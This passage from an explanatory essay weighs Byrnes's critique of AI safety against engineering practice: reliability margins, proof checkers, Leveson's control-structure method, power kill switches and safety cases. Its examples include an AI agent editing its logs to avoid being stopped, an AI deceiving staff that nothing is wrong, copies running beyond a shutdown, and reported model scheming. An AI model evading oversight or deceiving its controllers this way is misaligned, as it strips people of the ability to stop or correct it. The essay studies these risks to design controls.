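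High average strength doesn't help against an opponent who can choose the weakest point to attack, but some margins still do. Adding two random letters to a password makes guessing it 676 times as much work (26 × 26), whoever is guessing. The extra letters help because every guess has to match the whole password. They don't help if the attacker persuades the owner to reveal the password.

### Narrower goals

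A reader of the article replied to Byrnes that developers could aim for high reliability on much smaller tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of hacking 99.99% of the time. Similarly, car makers can make good brakes without solving every problem that cars cause.

Byrnes argues that a system can be reliable in one setting without being robust when the setting changes. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Even in the original setting, a model with 99.99% reliability that handles a million cases a day would fail about 100 times a day, and an attacker could collect the failures and reuse them.

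Narrow goals work where the developer can control what the AI affects. Suppose an AI only writes mathematical proofs, and a separate program checks every step. Even if the AI goes wrong in a way nobody has imagined, the checker will still reject a faulty proof. This protects against unanticipated errors as long as the AI has no other way to affect the world. It helps little with an AI that runs a company, where there is no comparable checker and conditions keep changing.

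Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to fail together from a common cause. This weakens another reader's suggestion that if 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre are trustworthy, they could watch the rest, much as institutions stay honest despite some dishonest staff.

### Starting from what must not happen

Leveson's method avoids the need to describe everything a system should do. It starts from the outcomes to prevent and treats safety as a matter of keeping control. In outline, the analyst takes four steps:

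1. List the unacceptable losses, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what can give orders to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, or stops too soon.
4. Work out how each of these could come about, and add constraints to prevent it.

One reader of Byrnes's article gives the example of equipment that lightning must not strike. The analyst treats being outdoors during a thunderstorm as a dangerous state and designs the system to avoid it, so nobody has to predict where the lightning will strike.

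For an AI agent, a dangerous state might be "running where nobody can stop it". An engineer can order the agent to stop, and uses the logs to decide when. The third step would show that the order may come too late if the logs are delayed, or not at all if the agent can edit them. The company could then store the logs where the agent has no access, which would help whatever the agent's reason for editing them.

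Byrnes answers part of this by arguing that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI reliably obeys the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience. This is a strong objection to rules the AI itself has to follow, but a weaker one to external constraints such as the separate logs.

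A switch that cuts the power to a data centre is another outside constraint. It is far simpler than the AI, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It would stop the AI systems in that building whatever had gone wrong, even if nobody had foreseen it. But it can't stop copies running elsewhere, and it is useless if the AI convinces the staff that nothing is wrong.

Leveson's method therefore shows that safety engineering does not need a complete description of good behaviour. Designers who use it have to foresee fewer causes of loss, though they still have to think of the losses themselves. The method does not provide the deep understanding of the AI that Byrnes demands, and an AI that can deceive its controllers can defeat constraints that depend on their judgement.

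### Safety cases

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system explain step by step why they think it is safe enough for a particular use, and give their evidence. British industries such as nuclear power have used them for decades, and several AI developers now plan to. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on release. They point out that an aircraft is not safe merely because it did not crash in tests, and that engineers also have to show how decisions throughout its design reduced the danger.

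Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards, reduce each one as far as is reasonable, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it. For example, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that extra training reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer would record the remaining scheming as a residual risk. Developers would continue this work after release until they retire the system.

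Such a case could help with drift, because someone has to update it when conditions change or a team drops a check. It could also make a margin harder to misread. If NASA's case had stated that the seals would not erode, the first eroded seal would have contradicted it, and officials would have had to explain why the shuttle was still safe.

A safety case is less useful against hazards it doesn't list. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazards an AI safety case should include, and they expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on AI. So although their proposal is a good answer to the complaint that AI companies ignore established practice, it does not supply the understanding that Byrnes says is missing.

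Writing an argument down also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. NASA's preflight reviews recorded the reasons for accepting risks such as the eroded seals. Over time, the reviewers accepted weaker reasons, partly because earlier flights had returned safely. Someone outside the team needs the power to stop the work when an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false.
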